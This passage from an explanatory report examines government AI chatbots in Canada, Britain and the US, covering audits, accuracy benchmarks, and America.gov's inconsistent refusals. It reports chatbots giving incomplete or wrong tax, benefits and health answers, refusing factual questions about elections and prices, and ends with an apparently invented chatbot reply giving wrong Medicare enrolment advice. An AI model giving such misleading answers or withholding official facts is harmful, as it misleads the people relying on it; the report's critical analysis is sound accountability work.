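Another advantage of phone calls is that the agency records them. The auditors needed those recordings to check what agents told real callers about their accounts. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services*, the agency keeps transcripts of chats with human agents but does not store users' chatbot history, though it retains their questions temporarily. A taxpayer who followed the chatbot's advice and later received a penalty might find that the agency had no record of the conversation.

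However, a recording helps the caller only if somebody acts on it. The auditors found that after an evaluator had identified wrong information in a call, the agency did nothing to correct it with the caller. The agency had the recording and knew about the error, so it was in a much better position to correct it than the operator of an anonymous chatbot would be.

### The Taxpayer Bill of Rights

The agency's Taxpayer Bill of Rights promises "complete, accurate, clear, and timely information". This promise goes further than the accuracy rules for environmental information because it also covers completeness and has none of their limits. Its wording does not exclude a chatbot's answers.

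Yet on its page about the chatbot, the agency warns that the information may not be fully accurate and tells people to use the tool "at your own risk". This is hard to reconcile with the Bill. Someone who came for a filing deadline wouldn't have received what the Bill promises, even if, as the agency could argue, the warning is itself clear and accurate information about an imperfect tool.

Despite its name, the Bill is a statement by the agency, not an Act of Parliament, so a taxpayer probably can't sue merely because an answer fell short of it. In practice it serves as a standard for judging the agency, and the auditors listed it beside the Income Tax Act as a source of their criteria.

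A taxpayer misled by the Canada Revenue Agency can ask it to cancel penalties and interest that resulted from the incorrect information. The agency decides these requests case by case, and its power to cancel does not cover the tax itself. At a hearing in October 2025, MP Gérard Deltell asked who pays when someone files a return in good faith on the agency's wrong advice. Bob Hamilton, the agency's commissioner, replied that it had processes for such cases but that they were "not ideal" (openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #11 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*).

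### What auditors and ombudspersons can order

The Auditor General can investigate, publish findings and recommend changes, but cannot order the agency to correct an answer, compensate a caller or withdraw a chatbot. MP Anthony Housefather noticed that the audit contained no recommendation about Charlie and asked whether the agency should scrap it. Auditor General Karen Hogan answered that this was "a management decision".

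The agency accepted all the recommendations addressed to it, whereas New York's technology office rejected all seven of the comptroller's. MPs also questioned the agency or its ministers at hearings in October, December and February. But change was slow. At the February hearing, an agency official said it was still working on the scoring system for agents and had to consult the union. The agency had promised to finish its review of that system by September 2026. It had also agreed to improve accuracy after a 2017 audit found problems with answers to general questions.

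The Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, François Boileau, handles complaints about the agency's service and can look into one person's case, which an audit based on samples does not do. His office, too, can only make recommendations. It works under a government order and reports to the minister (Office of the Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, *Annual Report 2025–2026*, 2026). In June 2026 it announced a surge in complaints and made seven recommendations to the agency (Office of the Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, *Taxpayers' Ombudsperson's 2025–2026 annual report highlights surge in complaints and seven recommendations*, 2026). Someone misled by the chatbot could complain to Boileau, but would still depend on the agency to cancel any resulting penalty.

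## GOV.UK Chat and how accuracy is measured

GDS has published an accuracy figure of 90% for GOV.UK Chat, which many articles repeat. The figure is an average over every topic, GDS's own team had a large part in producing it, and it probably leaves out unanswered questions. Canada's tax agency has published no accuracy figure for its new chatbot since launching it.

The chatbot runs on Claude and answers only from GOV.UK guidance. GDS opened it to users of its phone app on 26 March 2026 but did not announce it until the official launch on 14 May. By then, GDS reports, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the tool experimental and referred to a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy", although an error rate of one answer in ten is not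 clearly small.

### From 76% to 90%

The first public pilot began in 2024 with a web version. GDS recruited 10,136 users, who asked 23,838 questions. This version ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. The app pilot in October 2025 ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and was smaller, with 641 people asking 2,670 questions in four weeks. Measured accuracy rose from 76%, which GDS calls its earliest benchmark, to 90%.

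GDS attributes the rise of 14 percentage points to its data scientists and better models. But it changed the model, other parts of the system and the group of users between the pilots, so the published figures can't separate these two causes or rule out that the later questions were easier. Still, the rise is large, and it would be surprising if none of it were real.

In the app pilot, GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the tool's scope. If the 90% accuracy figure comes from that review, its sampling error is less than two percentage points either way.

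GDS's satisfaction figures are based on much less data. It reports that 73% of app users found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied. The app study analysed 45 survey responses, so those percentages correspond to 33 and 29 people. With so few responses, the true share who found it useful could be from about 59% to 84%. Users may well also find a wrong answer useful if they believe it.

### Six criteria and one figure

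GDS judges GOV.UK Chat on six criteria. The failures in this table are invented examples, and all concern the pensioner's question about her winter fuel payment.

| Criterion | What GDS looks for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer keeps strictly to the retrieved pages | A £40,000 threshold that no page mentions |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer deals with the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly | An explanation of Cold Weather Payments |
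| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches GOV.UK | A threshold that GOV.UK has since changed |
| Factual completeness | The answer has all necessary details | No mention that all taxable income counts |
| Reliability | Performance and answers stay consistent | "Yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday |
| Reputational safety | A low risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content | A joke about pensioners |

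Much of the scoring is automatic. GDS keeps a set of test questions with ideal answers, and a language model compares the chatbot's replies with them. The comparison produces scores for factual precision, normally the share of the reply's facts that are correct, and factual recall, the share of the ideal answer's facts that the reply includes. If the ideal answer has five facts and the reply gives four of them and nothing else, precision is 100% and recall is 80%. Neither score shows whether the missing fact was a minor detail or one that determines whether a pensioner owes money.

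Subject specialists also check answers, and ITPro reports that they include HMRC staff. For the headline figure, assessors rate an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content. This demanding test seems to cover completeness too, since GDS counts answers that address only part of a question as failures. But GDS hasn't published its test questions or separate scores for the six criteria or for individual topics, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the chatbot is on tax, for example.

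GDS also avoids fixes aimed at a single question, because it wants every change to work across all of GOV.UK's guidance. That is sensible engineering, but someone who reports a dangerous answer can't count on GDS to correct it. The responsible department could still rewrite the page the answer was based on.

### What happens to 100 questions

GDS says the tool answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to answers given, then out of 100 people who each ask an in-scope question, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

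GDS never says outright what the 90% is a percentage of, but the arithmetic rules out the most flattering reading. Ninety people can't have received accurate answers if only 88 received any. GDS might count a refusal as accurate, because it contains nothing false. In that case 78 people get an accurate answer and 10 an inaccurate one, which is almost the same result. Either way, a little under four people in five get what they came for. (This also assumes that the 88% and the 90% describe similar questions, which GDS doesn't confirm.)

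The answer rate depends on what GDS treats as in scope. GOV.UK Chat refused three times when a writer for Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, and again when the writer asked how to reduce the value of the estate for inheritance tax purposes. If GDS classes these as requests for advice, they are out of scope and the refusals don't lower the 88% answer rate. The user still gets no answer, even though some of the rules that would help are general.

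Some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and DSIT thinks the chatbot could deal with up to half of the queries, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. If 50,000 callers a day switched to the chatbot and the pilot's results held, about 4,400 of them would get an inaccurate answer and 6,000 would get no answer.

### The gifted house and the heating payment

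LITRG put a series of common tax questions to GOV.UK Chat in May 2026 and says the results suggested accuracy below 90%, though from a much smaller sample and on tax alone. Both results could be right. For example, if a fifth of all questions were about tax, 60% accuracy on tax and 97.5% on everything else would average 90%.

Some of the answers were good. LITRG asked whether someone with £5,000 in bank interest needed to file a tax return. The chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 limit for savings income, added that other circumstances could still require a return, and explained how HMRC collects the tax when no return is needed.

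The chatbot's answer about giving a house to a sister was much worse. It said that no tax would arise, which is right for some givers but wrong for others, who could face a large bill. Suppose a woman bought a house for £150,000, has always rented it out, and gives it to her sister when it is worth £250,000. The gift counts as a disposal at market value, so she has made a gain of £100,000 on paper and may owe capital gains tax on it, even though she received nothing. If the house had always been her main home, a relief would usually cancel the tax.

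The winter fuel answer, which ignored other income, had the same weakness. This omission is harder to catch than an invented rule would have been. If the chatbot had made up a £40,000 threshold, a pensioner who followed the link would have seen £35,000 and known that something was wrong. But the answer LITRG received seems to match the page, because her £33,000 pension is below the £35,000 limit. To find the error, she has to notice that the page refers to total income and realise that this includes her rent. The woman with the house may never open the link, since most people would expect to owe nothing on something they gave away.

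Which? got a similar answer about rental income. The chatbot correctly said that the first £1,000 is tax-free and gave the reporting limits and the registration deadline. It didn't say that a landlord must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting actual expenses. A landlord who claimed both would declare too little profit.

When GOV.UK Chat launched, The Times reported that Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer, had criticised its tax answers. The subjects included childcare and capital gains tax, according to Horton (2026) in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* describes one exchange from the newspaper's report, about a parent whose income would rise from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot reportedly said the parent would keep tax-free childcare because no upper income limit affected them at that level.

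There is a limit of £100,000 on expected adjusted net income. A parent on exactly £100,000 stays eligible, so the conclusion may be correct. But adjusted net income includes income other than salary, such as savings interest, and one more pound would end the parent's eligibility. A parent who has just read that no limit affects them won't be watching for this extra income.

DSIT disputed Neidle's claim that the answers were misleading and said the chatbot had responded appropriately, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*. Perhaps the two sides were applying different tests, since an answer can summarise the guidance fairly and still be unsafe for a parent to act on.

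### Is it better than a person?

Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". The published evidence doesn't establish this. GDS compares its chatbot with consumer AI assistants and with browsing or searching GOV.UK, but it has published no test in which helpline staff answered the same questions.

Murray may still be right, since the 17% accuracy that auditors found for answers on individual taxes in Canada would not be hard to beat. But that figure may not apply to British advisers, who answer different questions.

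Public Sector Network objects that the comparison is unfair in principle. A human adviser can ask for more information, look up the caller's circumstances or pass a hard case to a specialist, while the accuracy score covers only the chatbot's answer. The objection seems right about what to compare, but it doesn't show that human advisers would do better, because an adviser who could ask about other income may be too rushed to ask. A fair test would give the same made-up circumstances to people who phone and people who use the chatbot, let both groups ask follow-up questions, and check what each person ends up believing. The test wouldn't be expensive, and the minister's department could run it because it runs the chatbot.

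### Commercial assistants on British questions

GDS says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but gives no figures. The largest public test of language models on such questions is CitizenQuery-UK, which Majithia, Shinde and colleagues built for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, and describe in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026). The test has 22,066 questions with reference answers, covering all 16 subject areas on the GOV.UK home page.

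A language model wrote both the questions and the answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. It wrote as people of different ages, incomes and education, and imitated the style of real posts on forums such as Reddit. Three people checked a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs. The team then tested 11 models, most of them on 7,355 questions and the ChatGPT models on 500. The models answered from memory, without searching GOV.UK or the web.

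Scoring takes three steps:

1. Software checks whether the model declined to answer, and sets those replies aside.
2. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits each remaining reply into separate claims. The team had already split the reference answers into facts in the same way.
3. The same small model decides whether the reference answer supports each claim.

The score combines two fractions:

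precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the reply

recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference answer has five facts and a reply makes eight claims, four of them supported, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8 and the score is about 0.62. An average of 0.87 therefore doesn't mean that 87% of answers were right.

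Recall can also overstate how complete a reply is, because it counts supported claims rather than the facts they cover. A reply that spreads four of the five facts over five supported claims, and leaves out the exception, gets a perfect 1. The human checkers rarely found overlapping claims, which limits the problem, but a high score can't guarantee that nothing important is missing.

| Model | Average score | Median score | Standard deviation | Declined to answer |
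|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.6% |
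| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% |

The differences between models are fairly small, and Llama 3.1 8B may have scored its own answers too highly. The variation within each model is more worrying, because a user who has received several excellent answers has little reason to doubt a poor one. For ChatGPT 5.2, the typical answer scored 0.96 but the average was 0.81, which is roughly what would happen if four answers in five scored 0.96 and the fifth scored 0.2.

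The models almost never declined to answer. The software that detects refusals wrongly flags about 0.7% of valid answers, so only Kimi K2's refusal rate is clearly above the software's error rate. GOV.UK Chat leaves about 12% of in-scope questions unanswered, compared with 0.2% for the models. The higher rate is not necessarily worse, because a model that answers everything from memory must be guessing some of the time.

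Majithia and colleagues also gave the models three sample answers whose style they were to copy. Six models then made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower. This is awkward for public bodies, which like short answers, although a chatbot that retrieves official pages might not lose accuracy in the same way.

The Open Data Institute gives examples of the errors a low score can reflect. Llama 3.1 8B generated the false claim that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, an error that could cost the parent money. Qwen3 32B generated advice to a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available.

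Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found related errors in a smaller test. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the charity put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated information as current. Repeating questions daily is a good way to catch inconsistent answers, which CitizenQuery-UK can't detect because it scores one answer to each question.

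All the large developers in the CitizenQuery-UK table have since released newer models, and there seems to be no published retest on the same questions. The newer models probably contain more factual knowledge. Web search, which most people's assistants now have, should also reduce mistakes caused by outdated training data.

### Election answers in English and Spanish

A more recent American study did allow web search. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. They asked each model 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voters' questions, such as whether they can vote by mail. The other five contained false or misleading claims, to test whether the models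 would correct them.

For the ordinary questions, the researchers wrote out everything a voter would need to know and checked it against official sources. A language model flagged possible problems, and seven analysts then graded the answers. They marked an answer incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
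|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | Below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | About 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | About 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

In English, 16% of answers were incomplete and another 12% were outdated or inaccurate. In Spanish the figures were about 27% and 18%. Most of the gap therefore came from omissions. Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones, so a Spanish speaker had no obvious sign that anything was missing. "Can I vote by mail?" got a complete and accurate answer 77% of the time in English but only 42% in Spanish.

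Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat doesn't translate because the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. The Spanish results support that caution. But people in Britain who read little English may turn to a commercial assistant in their own language instead, and nobody seems to have tested how well those assistants explain British rules in languages such as Polish or Urdu.

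Models were much more likely to mention an exception when asked about the rule directly. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write four identifying digits on the ballot, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature check. Voters who have never heard of the rule can only ask broader questions about voting by mail, and of 36 answers to such questions, 9 mentioned the digits and only 4 of those explained the check.

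Citing official sources didn't reliably make answers more accurate. Government pages made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models. Answers with no citations were much worse, with only about a third complete. The models corrected about 90% of the false claims in both languages.

ISD's scores are probably lower than they would be nationally, because it chose states with recent rule changes or disputes. It asked each question once and tested five of the models through a developer connection instead of the app that voters see. The models are now at least about six months old, several have successors, and no retest seems to have been published.

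The UK government's AI Security Institute found that British voters who used chatbots to look up political issues in 2024 learned about as much as those who used search engines, so errors like these don't prove that chatbots leave people worse informed overall. An error matters more, though, when someone is looking up a deadline than when they are learning about a political issue.

### What score would satisfy a duty of accuracy?

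No score can show that an authority met its duty to a particular person. The Ombudsman's principles call for information that is accurate and complete, and giving 90 other people such information doesn't provide it to the woman with the house. The environmental accuracy rules also apply to the information itself, not to an average.

An accuracy score can still help a British authority show that it "reasonably believes" its environmental information is accurate, but only if the tests covered the subject of that information. A 90% average over all topics is very weak evidence that answers about flood warnings are accurate. Once an outsider has shown the authority that its chatbot gets a particular question wrong, the average no longer supports a reasonable belief that the chatbot's answer to that question is accurate.

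The EU rule depends on what was within the authority's power, so the other models it could have chosen also matter. On the same election questions, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, while four other models did so 61% to 66% of the time. An authority that chose one of the weaker models when a much better one was available at a reasonable price would find it hard to argue that it could have done no more.

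The pass mark should therefore depend on the question. If 10,000 people ask about a voting deadline, 99% accuracy gives 100 of them a wrong answer. A fixed reply checked by staff would avoid all 100 errors, so 99% is too low. For an obscure question that spans five pages of guidance, no fixed reply exists and few people would find all five pages. An 80% chance of a good answer might then be an improvement, provided the reply makes clear what it hasn't covered.

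That argument needs evidence about how well people find answers without the chatbot. In the web pilot, GDS ran 99 remote usability tests with five timed tasks per participant. GDS reports that the tool was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK and "comparable to using GOV.UK Search". It doesn't report what share of people reached the correct answer by each route, which is the figure a duty of accuracy would depend on.

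### Who should do the measuring?

GDS is well placed to measure the chatbot's accuracy because it has the conversations, understands the system and can call on specialists across government. It also decides which questions are in scope, sets the standard for the answers and benefits from a high score. This doesn't mean GDS reported the 90% figure dishonestly, but New York's technology office was in the same position, and its accuracy figure fell when auditors changed the denominator.

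The government says it already has outside scrutiny. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that GDS assesses GOV.UK Chat through user testing and "independent evaluation". She didn't name the evaluator. The AI Security Institute has tested the chatbot, but mainly for resistance to misuse. During the two pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick it into giving an inappropriate answer, and all failed. None of this shows whether the chatbot's answers on subjects such as capital gains tax are correct.

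An outside examiner could be a public auditor, as in Canada, or a body such as the Open Data Institute working under contract. It would need access to real conversations, because people outside government can only guess what users ask. GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months, but someone would have to remove personal details before sharing them. Tax and benefits specialists should judge the answers against the law as well as GOV.UK.

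A sample of about 400 answers would be enough for one overall accuracy figure, but a figure for each topic would need a sample of that size per topic. Ten topics would need about 4,000 answers, roughly three times as many as GDS reviewed in the app pilot. Reviewing them would be a lot of work for specialists, but little relative to the number of people who might rely on the answers.

Publishing the test questions would let others repeat the work, but developers could then tune the chatbot to those questions and raise the score without improving anything else. Majithia and colleagues dealt with this by publishing three sets of questions and keeping a fourth private. A public examiner could do the same, and replace the private set whenever the rules change.

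## America.gov and control over what the chatbot says

GDS tests factual accuracy by checking whether answers agree with GOV.UK, which works only if the official pages are right and nobody has told the chatbot to avoid the subject. Both conditions are in doubt at America.gov, the chatbot the US government launched on 29 September 2026. In its first two days it contradicted President Donald Trump, then refused some similar questions, and then answered them again. Its health answers also cite agencies that have made changes to their pages that many doctors call false.

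### One site for the whole government

Trump signed an executive order setting up America.gov at its launch in Washington. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and shared technology, runs the site, according to Stan's *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (2026). The National Design Studio, a White House office, built it, and Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia led the work. Trump had created the studio in August 2025 to make federal websites and services easier to use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

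The site runs on two language models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. It is unclear how it divides questions between them. Users can ask about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, and can speak or upload a PDF instead of typing. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the answers draw on more than 29,000 official sources. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the site's claim to turn "29,000 websites into one". GOV.UK Chat, by contrast, works from a single website. The more separate publishers a chatbot draws on, the more likely it is that two official pages disagree.

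For now, America.gov only provides information and links. In 2027 it is due to start handling forms, applications and renewals, including Medicare enrolment. Robles (2026), in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*, notes that the order requires agencies to integrate online services with more than 100,000 users a year, except for tax filing, the military and the intelligence agencies. People will sign in through the existing Login.gov system, and the site must not create a central system of records on Americans.

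The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, until 28 December 2026, a period of 90 days, to tell agencies how to connect. Agencies may therefore still be waiting for the details in early December. TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government* found the site useful but was unsure whether to trust where it is going. That caution seems fair, because a bad answer will do more harm once people can act on it in the same window.

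### The first two days

Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, followed the site through launch day. Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, compared results with colleagues at Axios the next day. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) carries a report from the news agency AFP, and Stan relays one from the Associated Press. Put together, they give this sequence in Eastern time:

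| When | Subject | Response | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, around the launch | Fraud in the 2020 election | None that changed the outcome | Associated Press, in Stan |
| Tuesday morning | Grocery prices | No sharp fall since January 2025 | Legum |
| Tuesday, while Trump was still speaking | "Political questions" | Refusals begin | Associated Press, in Stan |
| Tuesday afternoon | Grocery prices | Refusal | Legum |
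| Tuesday evening | Similar questions | Answers again | Legum |
| Wednesday, about 9:15am | The 2020 winner, the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021, Barack Obama's birthplace | Refusals | Lotz |
| Wednesday | The 2020 winner, asked from Arkansas | Joe Biden | Lotz |
| Wednesday | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | No | The Straits Times |
| Wednesday, by 4:47pm | The same three subjects as at 9:15am | Answers again | Lotz |

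The chatbot worded its refusals similarly. It told Lotz, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." AFP asked about election fraud on Tuesday and got a direct answer. When it asked about this again on Wednesday, the chatbot replied that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections".

The wording of a question also seemed to affect the response. A colleague of Lotz's in Florida got different responses when asking "Who won the 2020 election?" and when asking what federal sources say on the subject. But mentioning official sources didn't always help. When Lotz asked what official documents say about 6 January, the chatbot still refused to answer.

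When the chatbot did answer, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that it generally gave evidence-based answers backed by government records, even when these contradicted the administration. Some answers were less complete than they looked. In response to Trump's claim that tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Biden, the chatbot cited 139 Chapter 12 bankruptcies in 2023. That figure covers one year and one type of bankruptcy, and farms can also file under other chapters. Trump's number still looks far too high, but the 2023 figure alone doesn't disprove it.

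### New instructions or chance?

Someone may have changed the chatbot's instructions, either by editing the system prompt or by adding a filter that catches certain questions. This would explain why elections, grocery prices and Obama's birthplace all became off limits within a day. The three topics have little in common except that Trump has made disputed claims about them. Legum treats the administration's responsibility as settled.

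There are also innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, told Lotz that such questions may be right at the edge of what the model treats as too political, so it could answer or refuse "purely probabilistically". Gemini and Grok might handle the same question differently. America.gov also says that it may store some answers for up to two hours and give them to later users.

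Caching can't be the whole explanation, because a cache only repeats what a model or filter has already produced. It could explain why people in different places got different answers shortly after a change. It could also make the evidence look stronger than it is. An editor in New Jersey who asked the same questions as Lotz also got refusals, but these may have been stored copies of the replies Lotz got.

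Chance is harder to rule out. If the chatbot refused half of all such questions at random, three refusals in a row would happen one time in eight. But some refusals should also have occurred on Tuesday morning, before the reported change. They may have, and reporters had less reason to write about them.

The most likely explanation for the overall pattern seems to be that somebody changed the chatbot's instructions and later reversed the change, with caching and chance accounting for differences between users. That wouldn't mean anyone intended to protect the president. A technician might have tightened a filter because launch-day visitors were trying to provoke the chatbot, then loosened it after seeing how much it blocked. Rumman Chowdhury of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation told Lotz that the cause could be probability, but that the guardrails could also be making the output "ideologically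 aligned with what the president or his party wants".

GSA could settle most of this from its own records, if it kept them:

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| New instructions | A new system prompt or filter, dated just before refusals rose |
| Chance | About the same share of refusals every hour, under unchanged instructions |
| Two models | One model refusing far more often, and handling more of the questions at those times |
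| Caching | Identical text going to several users within two hours |

Even a dated change to the system prompt wouldn't reveal why someone made it. For that, investigators would need the emails or messages behind the change. (Freedom of information requests can reach such records, subject to the exemptions.)

Outsiders can detect some changes in the chatbot's answers without any records. They could ask the same question 20 times an hour from several places, varying the wording slightly to avoid cached answers. If refusals jumped from about 4 in 20 to about 16 in 20 from one hour to the next, chance would be a very poor explanation. But this only works if they start before the change, and nobody knew on launch day that one was coming.

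The government has explained very little. In a statement that did not mention the refusals, the White House said that updates to the site would continue, to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". GSA did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the guardrails. The chatbot told Axios that it could not share its internal instructions. Its account of them would have been weak evidence, because a model can describe its instructions wrongly.

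### Does it matter if the chatbot refuses?

A government could reasonably keep its service chatbot out of politics. People renewing a passport don't need it to assess a president, and supporters of every party need to be able to trust it. GOV.UK Chat also has a limited scope.

The refusals on America.gov are a problem because the questions were about official information. The National Archives publishes the electoral votes for each presidential election, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects grocery prices for the public to look up. These figures don't become commentary when a politician disputes them. If GSA wants to exclude elections or prices, it could publish a list of excluded subjects, apply it to everyone, and have each refusal link to the agency that holds the figures.

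The Freedom of Information Act probably doesn't require an answer, and the price data remained available from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This mainly hurts the people the site is meant to help, those who don't know which agency to look for.

Refusals are easy to see, but most users would not notice if someone told the chatbot to lead with the most flattering official statistic, because every sentence could still be true and linked to a genuine source. The attention that the refusals attracted might make that kind of instruction more tempting.

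### Thirty-seven health questions

In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, infectious disease specialist Gounder asked the site 37 questions for CBS News, on subjects including autism and vaccines, and found that it got some things right and others wrong. As with the reporters' tests in New York, hand-picked questions can expose serious mistakes but can't give an overall accuracy rate.

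The answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a health summit that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". But a chatbot limited to official sources isn't independent of the officials who control them, so it is poorly suited to giving a second opinion on government health advice.

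The CDC's page on autism shows why this matters. In November 2025, staff rewrote it to include the false claim that vaccines may cause autism. They also added the baseless claim that health authorities had ignored evidence of a link. Allen's *New Autism Guidance on CDC Website Angers Health Experts*, for KFF Health News, and CBS News' *CDC website changes to include false claim about autism and vaccines* both report the change.

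Suppose a parent asks America.gov whether vaccines cause autism, and the chatbot retrieves that page and summarises it accurately. The answer would match its source but be false, and a tester who checked it against official pages would pass it.

### When an official page settles the question

For many questions, the official page is a sufficient authority. The passport fee is whatever the State Department has lawfully set, so a chatbot that repeats the current fee is right. The official page is also sufficient for questions about what the government recommends. In *On NPR*, Gounder discusses changes that moved several childhood vaccines, including those for hepatitis A and B, from routine recommendation to a category based on risk. A third category, which includes the flu shot, leaves the choice to parents. A chatbot asked what the government recommends should report the current policy, even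 if most paediatricians think it unwise.

Editing an agency's web page, however, cannot change whether a vaccine causes autism. Official sources also contradict one another on this question. In 2009, judicial officers in the federal vaccine compensation programme rejected test cases claiming that vaccines had caused children's autism. A chatbot that retrieved those decisions could give the opposite answer to one that retrieved the CDC page.

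Better engineering doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. Gemini and Grok presumably learned the scientific consensus on vaccines in training, so an answer only loosely based on the page might correct it. If developers made the chatbot stick more closely to its sources, its answer on autism would become less accurate. But the stricter chatbot would answer nearly every other question better, so it would be unwise to loosen it because of a few bad pages. It would be more sensible to have the chatbot report the disagreement by stating what the page says now, when it changed, and what the main studies found.

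A political appointee who wanted a different answer could have staff edit the source page, remove it from the chatbot's index, or change the system prompt. Edits to a page are the easiest to catch, because outside archives keep old copies. Removing a page from the index leaves fewer traces, since the page stays online and the chatbot just stops citing it. The public can't see changes to the system prompt, and a single added line could affect answers about every agency.

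Officials do sometimes mark what they have changed. The National Cancer Institute's *Health Information National Trends Survey* (2025), a questionnaire about how people find and use health information, has a note at the top stating that two questions have been redacted under Trump's January 2025 executive order on gender. A reader of the document would see the note, but someone who asked a chatbot for a summary might not learn of the redactions, because the note is easy to leave out.

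The label "official government sources" also carries less weight with the public than it might suggest. In a national poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 38% of people were confident that federal health agencies base decisions on science, and 34% that they act independently. Fewer than half of Republicans, and fewer than half of Democrats, were confident on either point. For people without that confidence, the links matter more than the label, provided they lead to the evidence itself and not just to an agency's summary of it.

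### The Information Quality Act

Britain's environmental rules require some official information to be accurate. The closest general American rule is the Information Quality Act, a short passage in a spending bill that Congress passed in 2000. It requires OMB to issue guidelines for ensuring the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information that federal agencies disseminate. Each agency must adopt its own guidelines and let "affected persons" seek and obtain corrections.

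OMB's 2002 guidelines require objectivity, which means that information must be accurate, reliable and unbiased in substance, and that the agency must present it accurately, clearly and completely. The winter fuel answer that ignored other income would have failed this standard if an American agency had given it. Agencies must also review the quality of information before they release it. For a chatbot, they can do this only by reviewing the system and any fixed replies.

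OMB uses "integrity" to mean security, or protecting information from unauthorised changes, so the term doesn't cover political interference by officials who can authorise changes. Because the health secretary's own staff rewrote the CDC page on instruction, someone challenging it would have to argue that it is inaccurate or biased.

That would be a fairly ordinary use of the Act. The page is a fixed text, the CDC plainly disseminates it, and OMB expects especially high standards for influential scientific information. If the CDC corrected the page, the chatbot's answers should improve too. But the request goes to the department whose leaders support the new text. OMB has told agencies to show it their draft responses, but OMB also works for the president.

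### A correction request for an answer that has gone

A request about a chatbot's answer is harder. Here is an invented case. A retired bus driver of 66 left his job on 31 March 2026 and kept his employer's health insurance for 18 months under COBRA, a law that lets former employees pay to stay on the plan. On 30 September he asks America.gov when he has to sign up for Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' visits. The chatbot replies:

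> You can wait until your COBRA coverage ends. You will then have eight months to enroll without a penalty.

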